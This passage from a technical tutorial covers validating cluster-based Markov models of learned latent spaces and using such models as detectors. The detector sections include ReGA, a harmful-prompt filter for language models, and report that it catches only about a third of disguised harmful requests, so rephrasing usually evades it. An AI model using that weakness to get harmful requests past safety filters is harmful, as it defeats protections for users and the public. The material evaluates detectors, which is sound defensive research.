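An analyst can repeat the whole procedure with other choices and see how much the checker's probability changes. Large changes between random seeds mean the probability depends on arbitrary details of the clustering. Small changes are weaker evidence that the probability is reliable, because all the models share the same latent space and rollouts. The sepsis model, for example, was stable across seeds but sensitive to the minimum count for an action.

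Increasing $k$ can expose aggregation error. If the crash probability is 1% with 128 clusters, 2% with 256 and 4% with 512, there is no reason to trust the last number more than the first two. A stable result is encouraging, but every model may merge the same two situations if they lie close together in the latent space. Changing the inputs to the clustering can therefore reveal more than changing $k$. *Optimized parameter selection reveals trends in Markov state models for protein folding* warns that precise predictions of a protein's kinetics depend on the features chosen to describe it, and recommends cross-validation, which repeatedly scores a model on data not used to build it.

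Changing the behaviour policy tests the weights directly. Suppose braking from a cluster fails in 24 of 500 attempts under one policy and 80 of 500 under another. The estimated failure probabilities, 0.048 and 0.16, are almost six standard errors apart. Both policies took the same action in the same cluster, so the cluster must contain latent states that behave differently. With 256 clusters and three actions, there are 768 such comparisons. About 38 would look significant by chance at the 5% level, so the analyst needs a stricter threshold. The test cannot reveal a difference between latent states that neither policy visits.

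Chemists have a similar problem when their simulations are too short. Giangreco and Caflisch, also in the *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, note that the model's long-run distribution then usually stays close to the distribution of the data. Such a model only describes the data, and its output does not show that large regions are missing. They recommend also running at least one analysis that does not depend on clustering.

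### Running the checker's policy

The strongest practical test is to run the checker's chosen policy many times and compare how often the event occurs with the probability the checker computed. Suppose the checker computes a 2% chance of a crash within 100 steps, and the policy crashes within 100 steps in 15 of 300 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true probability is about 3% to 8%, so the model is wrong for this policy.

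Running the policy in both the world model and the environment helps locate the error. If the checker computes a probability of 1%, and many runs give 3% in the world model and 5% in the environment, then two percentage points of the error come from clustering and counting, and two from the world model.

This test needs about 3,000 runs without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that the crash probability is below 0.1%. If the analyst has already used the runs to relearn the model, as CASTLE does, a fair comparison requires new ones. Agreement on one property is also weak evidence of agreement on another, as the intersection study by Nie and colleagues showed.

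When the checker computes a maximum over all policies, testing can show that the model is wrong but not that it is right. If the computed maximum crash probability is 5% and some policy crashes 10% of the time, the model is wrong. But even if every tested policy crashes less than 5% of the time, an untested one may still crash more often than that.

### Splitting clusters

When a test fails, the analyst can look for clusters whose members have different futures. Most latent states occur only once in recorded data, so their transition probabilities are unknown. With a world model, the analyst can estimate them by restarting the model from the same latent state as often as necessary. Sampling the next step 500 times from each of 200 members takes 100,000 steps and estimates each member's failure probability with a standard error of at most about 0.02, whether that probability is 0.02 or 0.30.

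If a cluster's members fall into distinct groups, a classifier can learn a boundary between them from their latent vectors, as in Ginn and colleagues' method for string-rewriting machines. The boundary must depend only on the latent vector. A split based on what happened next would fit the data perfectly, but a running agent could not use it without knowing the future.

A split can also force further splits in the clusters that lead into the divided one, and in a continuous space this can go on indefinitely. The analyst needs a stopping rule, such as stopping when further splits change the crash probability by less than 0.1 percentage points for several rounds in a row. Even then, the next split could change that probability more than all the previous ones did.

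Splitting leaves fewer observations per cluster, so it may help to merge clusters that behave alike. *Improved coarse-graining of Markov state models via explicit consideration of statistical uncertainty* (2012) presents a way to merge the states of a Markov state model while accounting for the uncertainty in their transition probabilities. A cluster with few observations can look similar to its neighbours just because there is too little data to tell them apart, so an analyst should be reluctant to merge such clusters near a crash.

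### Collecting transitions where they matter

Some repairs need more data instead of different clusters. Chemists use the current model to decide where to start new simulations, a method they call adaptive sampling. Pairs of cluster and action with few observations are the obvious targets, but other pairs sometimes affect the result more.

For a fixed policy, the error formula of Aristoff and colleagues suggests a better rule for choosing where to collect new data. The effect of a wrong transition probability depends on how often a run visits the cluster and on how much the crash probabilities of the possible next clusters differ. Suppose that, for each of two clusters, the model wrongly shifts a probability of 0.1 from one next cluster to another. If a run visits the first cluster 50 times and the crash probabilities of its two next clusters differ by 0.01, the error is 50 × 0.1 × 0.01,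 or 0.05. If a run visits the second cluster once but the crash probabilities differ by 0.9, the error is 0.09. The new data should therefore come from the second cluster, even though runs visit it less often.

New rollouts can introduce their own bias. If the analyst always starts them from the latent state nearest a cluster's centre, that state gets too much weight in the counts. RiteWeight, which Aristoff and colleagues describe, tries to correct such imbalances by giving each recorded transition its own weight. It groups the data into random clusters, computes the long-run distribution of the resulting chain, and rescales the weights so that each cluster's total matches this distribution. It then repeats this with new random clusters. Two transitions that share a cluster in one round can fall in different clusters in the next, so their weights can gradually diverge. Under idealised conditions,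 the bias disappears as the data grow. The method cannot create transitions missing from the data, and each set of weights is right for only one policy.

### Cluster models as detectors

A cluster model can also serve as an alarm. Its probabilities don't have to be correct for this, as long as it scores unusual or dangerous cases differently from normal ones. Researchers can measure how well the scores separate the two on labelled test data, without a proof.

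Du, Xie and colleagues applied the idea to recurrent networks for speech and image recognition in *DeepStellar* (2019). They reduced the hidden vectors with PCA, divided the space into a grid of equal cells and counted the transitions between cells. They then compared inputs by how many cells and transitions they shared. This detected 89% of adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) for speech and 97% for images.

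In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied language models, whose hidden state for a single token (a word fragment) can have 131,072 numbers. They compared grids, k-means and Gaussian mixtures across 180 settings, and found that these choices strongly affected the quality of the finite model. They also collected measures of that quality, such as how many states and transitions in test data had never occurred before. The measures correlated with detection performance in different ways, so a model that scores well on one of them may still be a poor detector. For adversarial inputs, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) reached 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input gets a better score than a randomly chosen abnormal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

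*ReGA*, a 2025 preprint published in July 2026, narrows the problem to harmful requests. It starts with 256 safe and 64 harmful prompts, and the same prompts with replies. It takes the language model's middle-layer activations, keeps eight principal components and forms 32 clusters with k-means. As the language model processes a text token by token, the text becomes a path through the clusters.

The score is the sum of the share of safe texts in each of the last three clusters on the path and the probability of each transition between them. The developers count transitions only in safe texts, so a path that is unusual in safe texts lowers the score. In one example, which uses five clusters instead of three, a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities stays in a cluster where the share of safe texts is 0.92, then moves to one where it is 0.12. This transition has a probability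 of about 0.01 in safe texts. The request scores 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34, while a question about staying healthy scores 6.5.

Averaged over six language models, the AUROC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations. For prompts, the cluster shares alone gave 0.920 and the transitions alone 0.865, so the Markov chain helped. Five k-means runs on one language model gave AUROCs between 0.965 and 1.000. Other settings mattered more than the choice of k-means run. On the same model, 16 clusters with 16 components gave only 0.870 for prompts.

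Performance also depended on the test data. With the threshold that worked best on the training texts, ReGA recognised 87% of harmful inputs from other collections and 97% of ordinary ones. It recognised an average of 35% of prompts that disguise a harmful request, and 14% of those in the most varied collection. An attacker who can rephrase a request will therefore get past it most of the time. Its developers describe the protection as useful, which it may be as one of several filters.

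### Why a detection score is not a reachability probability

An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every safe input 0.9 and every harmful one 0.8 has an AUROC of 1, and so does one that gives them 0.2 and 0.1. But a reachability probability of 0.1 means something very different from one of 0.8.

ReGA's chain would also give misleading results in a model checker. Its transition probabilities describe only how safe texts move between clusters, and it has no initial distribution, so an analyst would have to supply one before running a query. If the chance of entering the cluster with a safety share of 0.12 were 1% per token from every other cluster, the checker would compute a 63% chance of entering it within 100 tokens, even though the transition counts came only from safe texts.

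The detector uses only the last two transitions of an existing text, but a reachability query multiplies transition probabilities over many future steps, so small errors accumulate. The next cluster also depends on what the user types, and the chain has no actions to represent that choice. Maximizing the reachability probability over everything a user might type would require transition probabilities for inputs that nobody has tried, including the disguised prompts on which the detector performs worst.
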